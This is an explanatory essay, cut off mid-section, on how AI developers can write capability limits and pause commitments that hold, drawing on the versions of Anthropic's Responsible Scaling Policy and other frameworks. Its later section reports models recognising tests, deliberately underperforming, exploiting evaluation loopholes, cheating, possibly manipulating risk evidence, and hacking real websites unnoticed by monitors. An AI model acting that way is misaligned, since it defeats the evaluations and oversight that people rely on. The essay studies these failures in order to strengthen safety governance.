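# How to design AI capability limits that stop work visibly instead of eroding unnoticed

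## What a commitment to stop is and where the idea came from

A stopping commitment is an AI developer's promise to halt the training, internal use or release of its models under stated conditions. Usually the condition is that a model has become dangerous in a specific way, such as being able to guide an amateur through building a biological weapon, before the developer has protections good enough to contain the danger. Companies publish these promises in longer documents called frontier safety frameworks, which link dangerous capabilities of "frontier" models (the most capable ones of their day) to the safeguards they require. The best-known framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

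A company gives up little when it makes such a promise. Keeping it becomes difficult later, when a model meets the condition and competitors are still moving. The company can then stop openly, or it can reword the limit, reinterpret it or change the tests behind it until nothing has to stop, without ever announcing that it has abandoned the limit. That slower outcome is quiet erosion, and how easily it happens depends a good deal on how the company first wrote the limit.

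### How developers build frontier models, and where they can halt

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes AI development as a series of overlapping stages. The developer collects and cleans a huge body of text, images and other data. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. The developer adds filters, tools and an interface, then deploys the system internally to its own staff or externally to customers and the public.

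Developers can test a model for danger at any point after pretraining begins. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of RSPs and now works at Anthropic, described the ideal test in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Testers would give amateurs basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and see whether they succeed more often than a control group without the model. Since nobody can run that experiment, developers use stand-ins. Some set volunteers laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute for the pathogen. Most ask the model written questions about biology or chemistry, which are easier than the real task, so a poor score is reassuring but a good score is only weak evidence of danger. Red teams, testers who play the part of attackers, try to get dangerous help out of the model despite its safeguards. Verification means the tests and arguments a developer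 uses to show that a model is below a danger level or adequately protected. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

A developer can halt before a training run starts, partway through it, before staff begin using the model, before release, or after release by turning away new customers. The choice matters because each halt addresses a different danger; withholding a release, for example, does not stop anyone from stealing the model. In version 1.0 of its RSP, Anthropic (2023) separated the risks of deploying a model from the risks of merely possessing one, such as theft or escape during internal use.

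Covering pretraining alone is also not enough. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when models run, so a company could fully keep a promise about pretraining while its models kept improving. Anthropic anticipated some of this in 2023 by defining "scaling" to include better algorithms as well as more computing power.

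### The parts of a stopping commitment

A complete commitment has six parts, and RSP 1.0 had some version of each. Anthropic built that policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), graded sets of safeguards loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 and described the abilities that would require ASL-3.

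| Part | What it settles | Anthropic's RSP 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that brings the stop into force | For ASL-3: a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or a 50% success rate on a set of self-replication tasks |
| Test | How and when the developer checks for the trigger | Evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months |
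| Stop | Which work ends | Training, if security measures for the next level are not ready; deployment, if its safeguards are not ready |
| Restart condition | What the developer must show before work resumes | A written definition of the next level with its security measures in place, or proof that the test had tripped too early |
| Amendment rule | Who may change the text, and how | Board approval after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's governing bodies; the public text changes before the new rule takes effect |
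| Outside witness | Who beyond the company can tell whether the limit is holding | The public, through test results that Anthropic would share after deployment "where possible" |

Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic designed its tests to trip early, to leave a safety margin over the fourfold interval between them. It aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the point where a test tripped and the level of real concern. A model that only just avoided tripping one test could use four times the effective compute by the next and still be short of that level by a factor of one and a half. If the tests tripped and the model proved close to the next level, training had to wait for the new safeguards. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights and its senior staff would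 consider deleting them.

Outside verification was the weakest part. A designated Responsible Scaling Officer had to report every quarter on how well the company was carrying out the policy, including any deficiencies, but the reports went to the board and the Trust. Outsiders had only the published text and whatever results Anthropic chose to release. This matters because people outside the company can't see whether a training run has been paused.

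Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, promises to stop training if its model scores above 60% on a test of troubleshooting work with pathogens, and to resume only after outside experts have tried for a month to get dangerous help from the model and failed. In April, halfway through training, the model scores 71%.

In one ending, Larkfield halts the run that week and publishes the score and the condition for resuming. When the experts' report comes out in September, everybody can see whether Larkfield has met its own terms.

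In the other ending, Larkfield's researchers notice that some questions resemble material on the public web. They drop those questions, the score falls to 58%, and training continues. The summer revision of the policy replaces "scores above 60%" with "shows significant capability in the company's overall judgement". By winter, "stop training" has become "apply further safeguards, which may include a pause". Nobody at Larkfield decides to abandon the limit, and there is no day when a journalist could report that the company has abandoned it.

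The first step in the second ending may have been correct. Models do sometimes pass tests by relying on memorised material, as Karnofsky warned in the Carnegie Endowment primer, and RSP 1.0 allowed Anthropic to replace a test that had proved too cautious. A sensible limit has to allow for such corrections. But under RSP 1.0 Anthropic would pause, analyse, build the new tests and change the public document before resuming training, whereas Larkfield changed the test while the run went on.

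### From a proposal to a dozen frameworks

The term "responsible scaling policy" comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published on 26 September 2023, defines an RSP as a policy that states what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions going further would be too dangerous. METR credited much of the intellectual content to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and thanked Karnofsky for help with framing.

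METR asked for five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. In METR's examples, a developer that could not prevent its model from helping with bioweapons would have to keep the model from everyone, including its own staff. If it could not secure the weights against theft, it would have to stop developing models with such capabilities. For abilities that might lead to human extinction, METR suggested that a developer might commit to an indefinite pause. It also proposed an exception for a company whose competitors were advancing rapidly.

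METR thought the scheme could win over both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought the worry was premature, because a conditional halt would take effect only if the danger appeared. Some readers feared that companies would offer RSPs in place of regulation. A month after publication, METR revised the page to clarify that it considered RSPs a first step and not a substitute for regulation.

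Anthropic had published first, on 19 September, after substantial advice from ARC Evals. It committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to comply with the safety procedures, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2023) hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies and so compete to solve safety problems, a "race to the top". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's interest in such policies, the company called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP.

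Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks. The companies pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

Karnofsky's primer followed in September 2024 and described the general form, which it called an if-then commitment, a term he credited to another paper. If a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if necessary. In his example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person has a college education, around $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.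 Y must reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice and make it highly unlikely that terrorists could obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky noted that this probably means pausing at the first warning signs, since a company cannot easily un-train a model.

The companies' own wording was often looser. Under Google DeepMind's framework, as Karnofsky quoted it, if a model reached the warning level too soon, the company would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests, so it could comply without ever stopping.

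By December 2025, twelve developers had safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Six had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development, and Cohere had neither. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

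These counts make the frameworks look somewhat better than they are. Bengio and colleagues, summarising the same companies' policies, list a halt to development at the highest risk level for OpenAI and Meta, but only further review and mitigations for Microsoft, and a detailed assessment that a committee must approve for NVIDIA. A summary table omits detail, but it is not a good sign that informed readers can disagree about whether a document contains a commitment to stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers' frameworks, found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict what a company would do or to determine whether it had done what it promised. A company that copied the best current practice on every point would score 54% in that assessment, three times the median.

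### What the proposal was for

In February 2026, when Anthropic removed the implied pause commitment from its policy, Karnofsky wrote an essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that gives three goals for his 2023 work on RSPs. He wanted to push companies to build protections urgently, because falling short of a public standard would embarrass them. He wanted a testbed for practices that regulators could later require. He also wanted more agreement about what the risks were and whether models were becoming dangerous. A substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal". He thought it conceivable that a few developers far ahead of the rest might slow down somewhat, but none of his goals depended on it.

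Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, interpreted the same idea very differently in October 2023. His essay *RSPs are pauses done right* addressed campaigners who wanted AI development to pause. He argued that they presumably had some condition in mind for ending the pause, so they should ask for RSPs to include it. Developers would stop scaling when a model reached a capability benchmark and resume when they met a safety target, and governments would later make the arrangement law. For models that might be able to seize control from humans, he wanted the policy to explicitly leave the safety target unspecified, because nobody yet knew what test could show such a model to be safe. Scaling would stay blocked unless researchers developed such a test.

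Karnofsky led the 2026 revision and is defending it. His account is a recollection, and he says it covers his own thinking, not METR's. His earlier writing partly supports him. In 2024 he had already written that one should not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. But the 2023 documents are closer to Hubinger's account. METR listed readiness to pause among the components of a good RSP, and Anthropic explicitly promised a pause. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding unilateral promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

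I think the two readings are compatible if the pause was mainly a threat meant to make companies hurry, and those who wrote it never much expected to carry it out. The problem is that such a threat needs very little preparation until the pause is due. Hubinger counted it as an advantage that the strictest conditions applied only to future models, since companies give up future value more readily than present value. That same preference gives them a reason to reconsider once those models arrive.

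Critics spotted this problem early. One commenter on Hubinger's essay worried that safety advocates would get something they thought implied a later pause, and that companies would then "decide not to interpret things that way" when it counted. The commenter wanted policies to say openly that a pause might last for years, and to distinguish what a company would do alone from what it would do under an international agreement. The commenter also wanted any cautious default to stay in force until someone had made a compelling case for relaxing it and outsiders had reviewed that case.

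## Writing the trigger, the stop and the restart condition

Larkfield's limit eroded because its trigger was a score on a test that Larkfield could change. A drafter can choose from four main kinds of trigger: the computing power used in training, a test score, a description of a dangerous ability, or the lack of an accepted safety case. The kinds that are easiest to measure tend to be the worst indicators of danger, so a sensible clause combines several.

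### What trips the limit

Training compute is the easiest trigger to measure. A developer knows how many chips it ran and for how long, and an auditor could check the figure. The developer also knows the figure before training starts, so a compute limit can prevent a dangerous model from being trained. But compute predicts ability only loosely, and a limit on pretraining compute misses gains from post-training and from computing power used when models run. Counting effective compute captures some of those gains, but someone, normally an employee of the developer, has to estimate how much computing power each improvement in method is worth. Compute is more useful for deciding when to test than for deciding when to stop, and Anthropic used it to decide when to test in RSP 1.0.

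When the trigger is a test score, anyone who sees the score can tell whether the model crossed the line. But most tests are much easier than the dangerous task. Karnofsky (2024) pointed out in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that once models pass such tests, the results can neither reassure anyone nor give a clear sign of danger. The problem has since become worse for at least one important ability, AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

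Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. When Anthropic reviewed its compliance in October 2024, it found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. But a developer that wanted a low score could get one by leaving out these techniques, without falsifying anything.

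A trigger that describes a capability tracks danger best because it describes the danger itself, but it is also easy to interpret it so that it doesn't apply. Karnofsky quoted Google's early wording, "significantly enabling a non-expert", and OpenAI's, "meaningfully improved assistance", as examples that leave a lot of room in deciding how to test for them. Numerical thresholds remain rare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored eight of twelve developers at 10% or less for quantitative thresholds. xAI included some in a draft of its framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. Nothing in the study shows that the results caused the removal, but anyone relying on the draft would have wanted an explanation.

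Karnofsky's remedy is to pair each description with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that a developer could in principle run. For weapons, the model might have to walk an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Testers can then design tests that are easier to run and that a model would have to pass before it had any chance at the limit eval, so failing one is good evidence of safety. A model that passes the limit eval might still be harmless outside the laboratory, but there is no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky argued that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability, and act accordingly.

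He also wanted to reserve such triggers for dangers with a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion. And he wanted them only where the protections would be hard to build, because a developer should just make an easy fix.

The last kind of trigger stops work unless the developer can make a convincing case that it is safe to continue. Anthropic moved towards this in October 2024. According to the change log in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2.0 replaced prespecified tests with an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold. The company reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or be triggered too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

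These are good reasons, and the approach has the advantage that missing evidence counts against the developer. But there is no score to check, so the outcome depends on who has to accept the argument. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that this kind of catastrophic risk was very low. Nothing in the policy requires work to stop when an outside reviewer reaches that view. A safety case is probably the easiest trigger to game if the developer can accept its own, but it may be the hardest if an independent reviewer has to accept it.

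### How much margin a buffer gives

Developers test at intervals, so a limit needs a margin to cover capability gains between tests. RSP 1.0 combined a sixfold buffer with a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute.

A model that passed at effective compute C was covered up to 6C, which was 1.5 times the 4C at which its next test was due.

That factor has to cover every error in the count. Suppose researchers find a better way to fine-tune the model, which improves it as much as doubling the compute would, and nobody adds this to the total. The model reaches the limit of 6C when the record shows only 3C, before the next test is due at 4C. By the time of that test, it performs like a model at 8C. In general, a buffer of b with tests at every k-fold increase covers an uncounted gain of up to b ÷ k. To cover a doubling, Anthropic would have needed either an eightfold buffer or a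 test at every threefold increase.

A fixed buffer also runs out sooner as progress speeds up. Anthropic's example of a normal year combines a threefold increase in compute with a threefold improvement in algorithms, for a ninefold gain in all. At that pace, a sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months. If the rate of progress doubles, the yearly gain becomes 9 × 9 = 81-fold, and the buffer lasts less than five months.

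RSP 1.0's second rule protected against this by requiring a test at least every three months. Version 2.0 kept the fourfold rule but lengthened the calendar interval to six months of accumulated post-training improvements, because teams were running frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. At the doubled pace, the old buffer would run out in less than six months. The fourfold rule should force an earlier test, but it covers only the gains that someone has counted.

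Version 2.0 also replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's performance. Anthropic said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right buffer confidently. In a compliance review published at the same time, it admitted that the tests in one domain had never been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that staff had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company thought this posed minimal risk while abilities improved smoothly with scale, and added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

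The argument about the science is convincing, since a precise number that nobody can justify gives false comfort. But the number also made breaches easy to identify. The same review reported that one round of tests had finished three days late, a trivial breach that anyone could see because the rule said three months. The missing buffer was a more serious failure, and it was found for the same reason, whereas nobody can catch a company failing to meet an informal estimate. A drafter who can't defend a buffer might do better to keep a provisional number, label it a guess, and test more often.

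### The AI research threshold, reworded

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for AI research and development (AI R&D) more often than any other. An AI that greatly speeds up AI research could bring on all the other dangers before anyone has protections ready. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* reproduces the single threshold introduced in version 2.0, which a model meets by either fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

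In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) made the two halves separate thresholds, AI R&D-4 for the entry-level researcher and AI R&D-5 for the acceleration. Anthropic would treat AI R&D-5 as crossed if it observed or projected that the effective training compute of the world's most capable model would grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. This definition had a clear measure and a fixed baseline, but it counted growth from any cause, so a company could have triggered it simply by buying an enormous number of chips.

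Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, removed the entry-level threshold. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that ruling out that threshold was becoming increasingly difficult. The remaining threshold applied once Anthropic judged a model able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one. The new wording required the model to be the cause of the speed-up, but no longer specified how to measure "AI progress". Readers noticed that the phrase could mean either doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity may speed up progress much less, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same chips.

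In April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* settled on the pace of capabilities as its measure of progress. Either of two conditions would cross the threshold. The first was that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second was that Anthropic would "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. For the second condition, automation also had to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend had to be one that could lead to even greater acceleration.

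This closed one gap but opened another, because the baseline became an estimate of progress without AI instead of the historical rate. If ordinary sources of progress dried up and AI tools made up the difference, progress could be twice what it would have been without AI, yet no faster than before. In July, Anthropic excluded this case in version 3.4. Progress now has to be double both the expected rate without AI and the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI help. Version 3.4 also requires that continuing the trend "seems likely to" bring greater acceleration, where version 3.1 required only that it "could".

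The table applies each version of the acceleration test to four cases. It assumes that the average and fastest rates of progress without AI help have both been ninefold a year, so double the rate is 81-fold a year.

| Case | v2.1 | v3.0 | v3.1 | v3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles researchers' output, but progress rises only to 20-fold a year | No | Arguable | No | No |
| Without AI, progress would fall to threefold a year; AI keeps it at ninefold | No | Arguable | Yes | No |
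| Huge spending on chips brings 81-fold progress with little help from AI | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI raises progress from ninefold to 81-fold, and the trend looks likely to steepen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The four versions agree only on the last and most dramatic case. Anthropic described the April edits as mostly clarifications and gave a reasonable argument for the July edit, that if progress is steady, one might expect it to stay steady. But the July wording sets a higher bar, and it took effect one week before an outside evaluator found the result very close.

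That date was 15 July, the cut-off for the models in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

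A value of 1.97 would have been hard to judge however the threshold was worded. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's broader estimate as roughly a doubling compared with March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3, which puts a threshold of exactly two in the middle of the range.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. This counts against the suspicion that it had rewritten the threshold to avoid ever crossing it. It also shows why the words "or expect" are useful, since benchmark trends reveal faster progress only after the research behind them is finished. Anthropic had acknowledged in an earlier amendment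 that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only afterwards. However, outsiders have to trust a forecast. According to Zinner, the filing does not specify which future models it means, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that a leading developer whose model technically crosses a threshold in a harmless way will change the threshold or otherwise ignore the crossing. He would like developers to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count. Badly worded thresholds are hard to honour in this way, and drafters can make it easier by filling in a table like the one above before publishing. Each cell marked "arguable" is a dispute the company will otherwise have when it has to decide about a real model.

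### What stops, and on whose order

Under version 3.4, meeting the AI R&D threshold leads to security projects, closer monitoring of internal work and, where a risk report has significant redactions, outside review. Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything outright. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

Even then, the trigger and the stop do not quite match. The delay clauses apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of future models, but said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. One clause also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so whether it applies depends on a date that the company has not given. A drafter can avoid this mismatch by using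 the same unit for the trigger and the stop. If a trend sets off the trigger, the stop should cover the work driving that trend.

The drafter also has to match the stop to the danger. To prevent a model from helping with weapons, the developer has to hold back the release and secure the weights. For automated AI research, the stop has to cover internal deployment, because a company could hold back every release while its own staff used the model to build the next one. If the worry is that training will produce a model nobody can control, the stop has to come during training, and it should cover post-training as well as pretraining. Models already released are the most awkward to stop, because customers have built products on them. A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw it, so its last chance to stop such a model is before release.

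Who has to act also matters. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what development or deployment follows. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are told afterwards, unless the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers already pose, in which case both must approve it. The same two people can therefore judge the evidence and decide whether to stop, and the officer also makes judgement calls on what the policy means. Elsewhere the arrangements are vaguer still. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports a median score of 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer.

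That study offers the most systematic comparison of stop clauses. Researchers at SaferAI assessed twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two more reviewed the results. Scores ran from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment, and "may consider" earned less than "will". The team scored only what each framework promised and could not tell whether a company kept its promises or whether a promised process would work. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write one of the frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42.

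One criterion was whether the developer had a clear policy to pause development until its controls were sufficient. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50%, which on this scale means a structured approach with important gaps. The other eight developers, including Google DeepMind, scored 25% or less. The table shows why no developer scored higher. All rows but the last describe frameworks as they stood in 2025.

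| Developer | What stops | What weakens the promise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Further development, at the "critical" capability level | No provision for withdrawing released models |
| Meta | Development, if protections fail | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| xAI | The system concerned, which xAI "may temporarily fully shut down" | The word "may", and a condition that risks be "material and unjustifiable" |
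| Google DeepMind | Less clear; its 2024 text let it adopt extra protocols instead of pausing | Heavy use of discretionary wording throughout the framework |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Training of more capable models; withdrawal of released models as a last resort | Looser wording for deployment, such as acting "promptly" to reduce interim risk |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Development and deployment of highly capable models, "as needed" | Applies only when Anthropic has a clear lead, or when all relevant competitors have strong protections |

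SaferAI's scale is coarse, with no step between 25% and 50%, and it is hard to see xAI's "may temporarily" as equal to OpenAI's commitment to halt. Anthropic's 50% is also for a document that no longer applies. Version 3.4 would probably score lower, because it says only that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its delay clauses do not cover.

### What permits a restart

If a halt has no stated end, the company can resume work only by rewriting the rule, which puts it under pressure to do so. A vague end is not much better, because the company can declare the condition met whenever waiting becomes too expensive. The restart condition therefore needs to be as precise as the trigger, but in the 2025 frameworks it was less precise. No developer scored above 10% for measurable standards for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (tricks for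 getting around a model's refusals).

OpenAI did best at describing such safeguards, scoring 75%. It named resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring for harmful use, and restricting access to vetted users. But it scored 10% on protection against theft, the lowest of the twelve, because it declined to state what level of security would be enough. This undermines one of the firmer halt commitments in the table. If OpenAI stopped development over the security of its weights, nobody outside the company could say what it had to achieve before restarting. Google DeepMind's halt commitment was weak, but it tied its security targets to levels published by the research organisation RAND. A good clause would combine OpenAI's firmer halt with security targets like Google DeepMind's.

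Some restart conditions have nothing to do with safety. Under version 3.4, if Anthropic is in the lead, it delays until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, work resumes with the danger unchanged. There may be good reasons to allow that, but the company should then announce that it restarted because of competition, so that nobody mistakes the restart for a safety finding.

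For some dangers, nobody yet knows what evidence would be enough to show that a model is safe. In 2023, Hubinger openly left the safety target blank for the most dangerous models. A clause can honestly leave it blank if it names who will approve a standard once researchers propose one. Otherwise, an executive who wants to restart a paused training run will be the first to set the standard.

### A model clause

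Here is how Larkfield might have written its limit on help with biological weapons. The numbers are placeholders, and a real developer would need its own specialists to set them.

> 1. This clause concerns models that can guide a person with basic scientific training through making and releasing a biological weapon.

The description specifies a user and a complete task so that specialists can build a limit eval around it, which they could not do with a phrase like "significant capability in biology".

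> 2. Larkfield will run the tests in Annex A whenever effective compute reaches three times that of the last model to pass, and at least every three months.

With a sixfold buffer, a threefold interval leaves room for a doubling that goes uncounted. The sixfold figure is a guess, so the calendar rule applies even when the compute record shows little growth.

> 3. The stop begins if a model scores above 60% on the tests as they stood when testing started, or if the named outside reviewer has not accepted a safety case for the model by fourteen days after a test is due.

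Locking the test version would have prevented Larkfield from lowering the score from 71% to 58% by changing the test while training continued. Larkfield could still have corrected a flawed test, but only during the halt. The second condition covers late tests as well as weak arguments.

> 4. Within 24 hours Larkfield will halt all training of the model and its successors, withdraw the model from all staff except the safety researchers listed in Annex B, and suspend any planned release. If the model is already public, Larkfield will block its use for biology at once, and will withdraw it after thirty days unless clause 6 is met.

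"All training" includes post-training. Safety researchers need the exception because they have to build and test the protections that would end the halt, and a list of names keeps the exception from growing. The thirty days are a compromise to give customers time to move, and a more dangerous model would justify a shorter period.

> 5. The stop takes effect without a decision by anyone. The safety officer will publish the date and the reason within three days. The chief executive may not suspend it.

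Under this clause, work stays stopped if nobody acts, whereas most frameworks let it continue until an executive orders a halt. The board could still amend the clause, so this protection depends on the rule for amendments.

> 6. Work may resume when the outside reviewer publicly confirms either (a) that the model, with its safeguards off, has failed the full laboratory exercise in Annex C, or (b) that outside experts have tried for thirty days and failed to get usable weapons advice from the model with its safeguards on, and an audit has found its weights secure against the attackers listed in Annex D.

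The first route is for false alarms. Annex C is the limit eval. If a model cannot guide an amateur through a harmless exercise of the same difficulty, it probably tripped the cheaper test too early. The second route is for models that are dangerous, and it requires Larkfield to show that its protections work. A competitor's new release does not satisfy either route. The laboratory exercise will be slow and expensive, so Larkfield should design it and recruit the volunteers before it needs them. Otherwise, a false alarm could hold up training for months.

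## Deciding what happens when tests can no longer show a model is safe

Larkfield's clause stops work unless an outside reviewer accepts the case that the model is safe. It could instead have let work continue unless somebody showed that the model was dangerous. The choice of default matters most when test results are unclear, as they now often are for the most capable models, because whether work continues then depends on the default.

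### How verification falls behind

A low enough score on a capability test clears a model, and a high score flags it. Most tests are easier than the real task, so eventually every new model gets flagged, and researchers call the test saturated. Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests of AI research had begun to saturate by its August 2026 risk report, according to a news report on the brokerage site Webull (2026). The company still believed that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, but it was less confident than before.

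The measures that still work can give conflicting results. The August report covered an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 was ahead by only about a month of normal progress on a broad index of ability. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, released in June. Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, had scored 54.8% on the same test, so some of these differences are probably noise.

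Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform to hide a skill, or it might behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026* lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic argued that this only partly undermines its assessments of how models behave. Mowshowitz thinks it undermines them much more if the model is dangerously misaligned, which is the case the assessments are meant to catch.

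Testers can look for deliberate underperformance by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and revealed many cases of cheating. This method works only while the written reasoning accurately reflects what the model is doing. If a developer rewards or penalises that reasoning in training, the model may learn to write what the graders like. Mowshowitz's account of the August report includes a disclosure that Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to quite a lot of this pressure.

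Testers are also short of time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) observes that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. Release schedules are not extended to allow for this. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a summary of part of the system card (the developer's published document on a model's tests and safeguards) for Mythos Preview, notes that outside testers worked under severe time constraints, so their results were only a lower bound on what the model could do. Testers may also receive an unfinished model. Britain's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the early version of Mythos Preview that it first tested and the final one.

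When tests can no longer show whether a model is safe, the decision rests on people's opinions. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a biology exercise that Anthropic ran before releasing Mythos 5.2 in November. Graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model remained below its threshold for help with novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have crossed the threshold, and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. Most of the exercise's figures are guesses about how the work would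 have gone without the model, so they are less precise than they sound.

Developers increasingly get their evidence from AI systems too. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic warned that AI systems might come to do much of the research behind risk assessments while also being able to manipulate the evidence. It recommended that developers in that situation carefully consider whether much of the key evidence is suspect. The August risk report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. By Mowshowitz's account, Claude raised a sensible concern that training may have shaped the models to do well on the measures Anthropic later used to judge them. A review from Claude is useful when it finds real faults, but its approval would be much weaker evidence, because a model with something to hide would approve too.

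Automated monitoring has failed to catch problems as they happened. In one evaluation, models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records.

### What a bad test leaves behind

Suppose Larkfield thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is over the line. This starting estimate is called a prior. Larkfield's test misses 30% of models over the line and clears 90% of those below it. These figures are invented.

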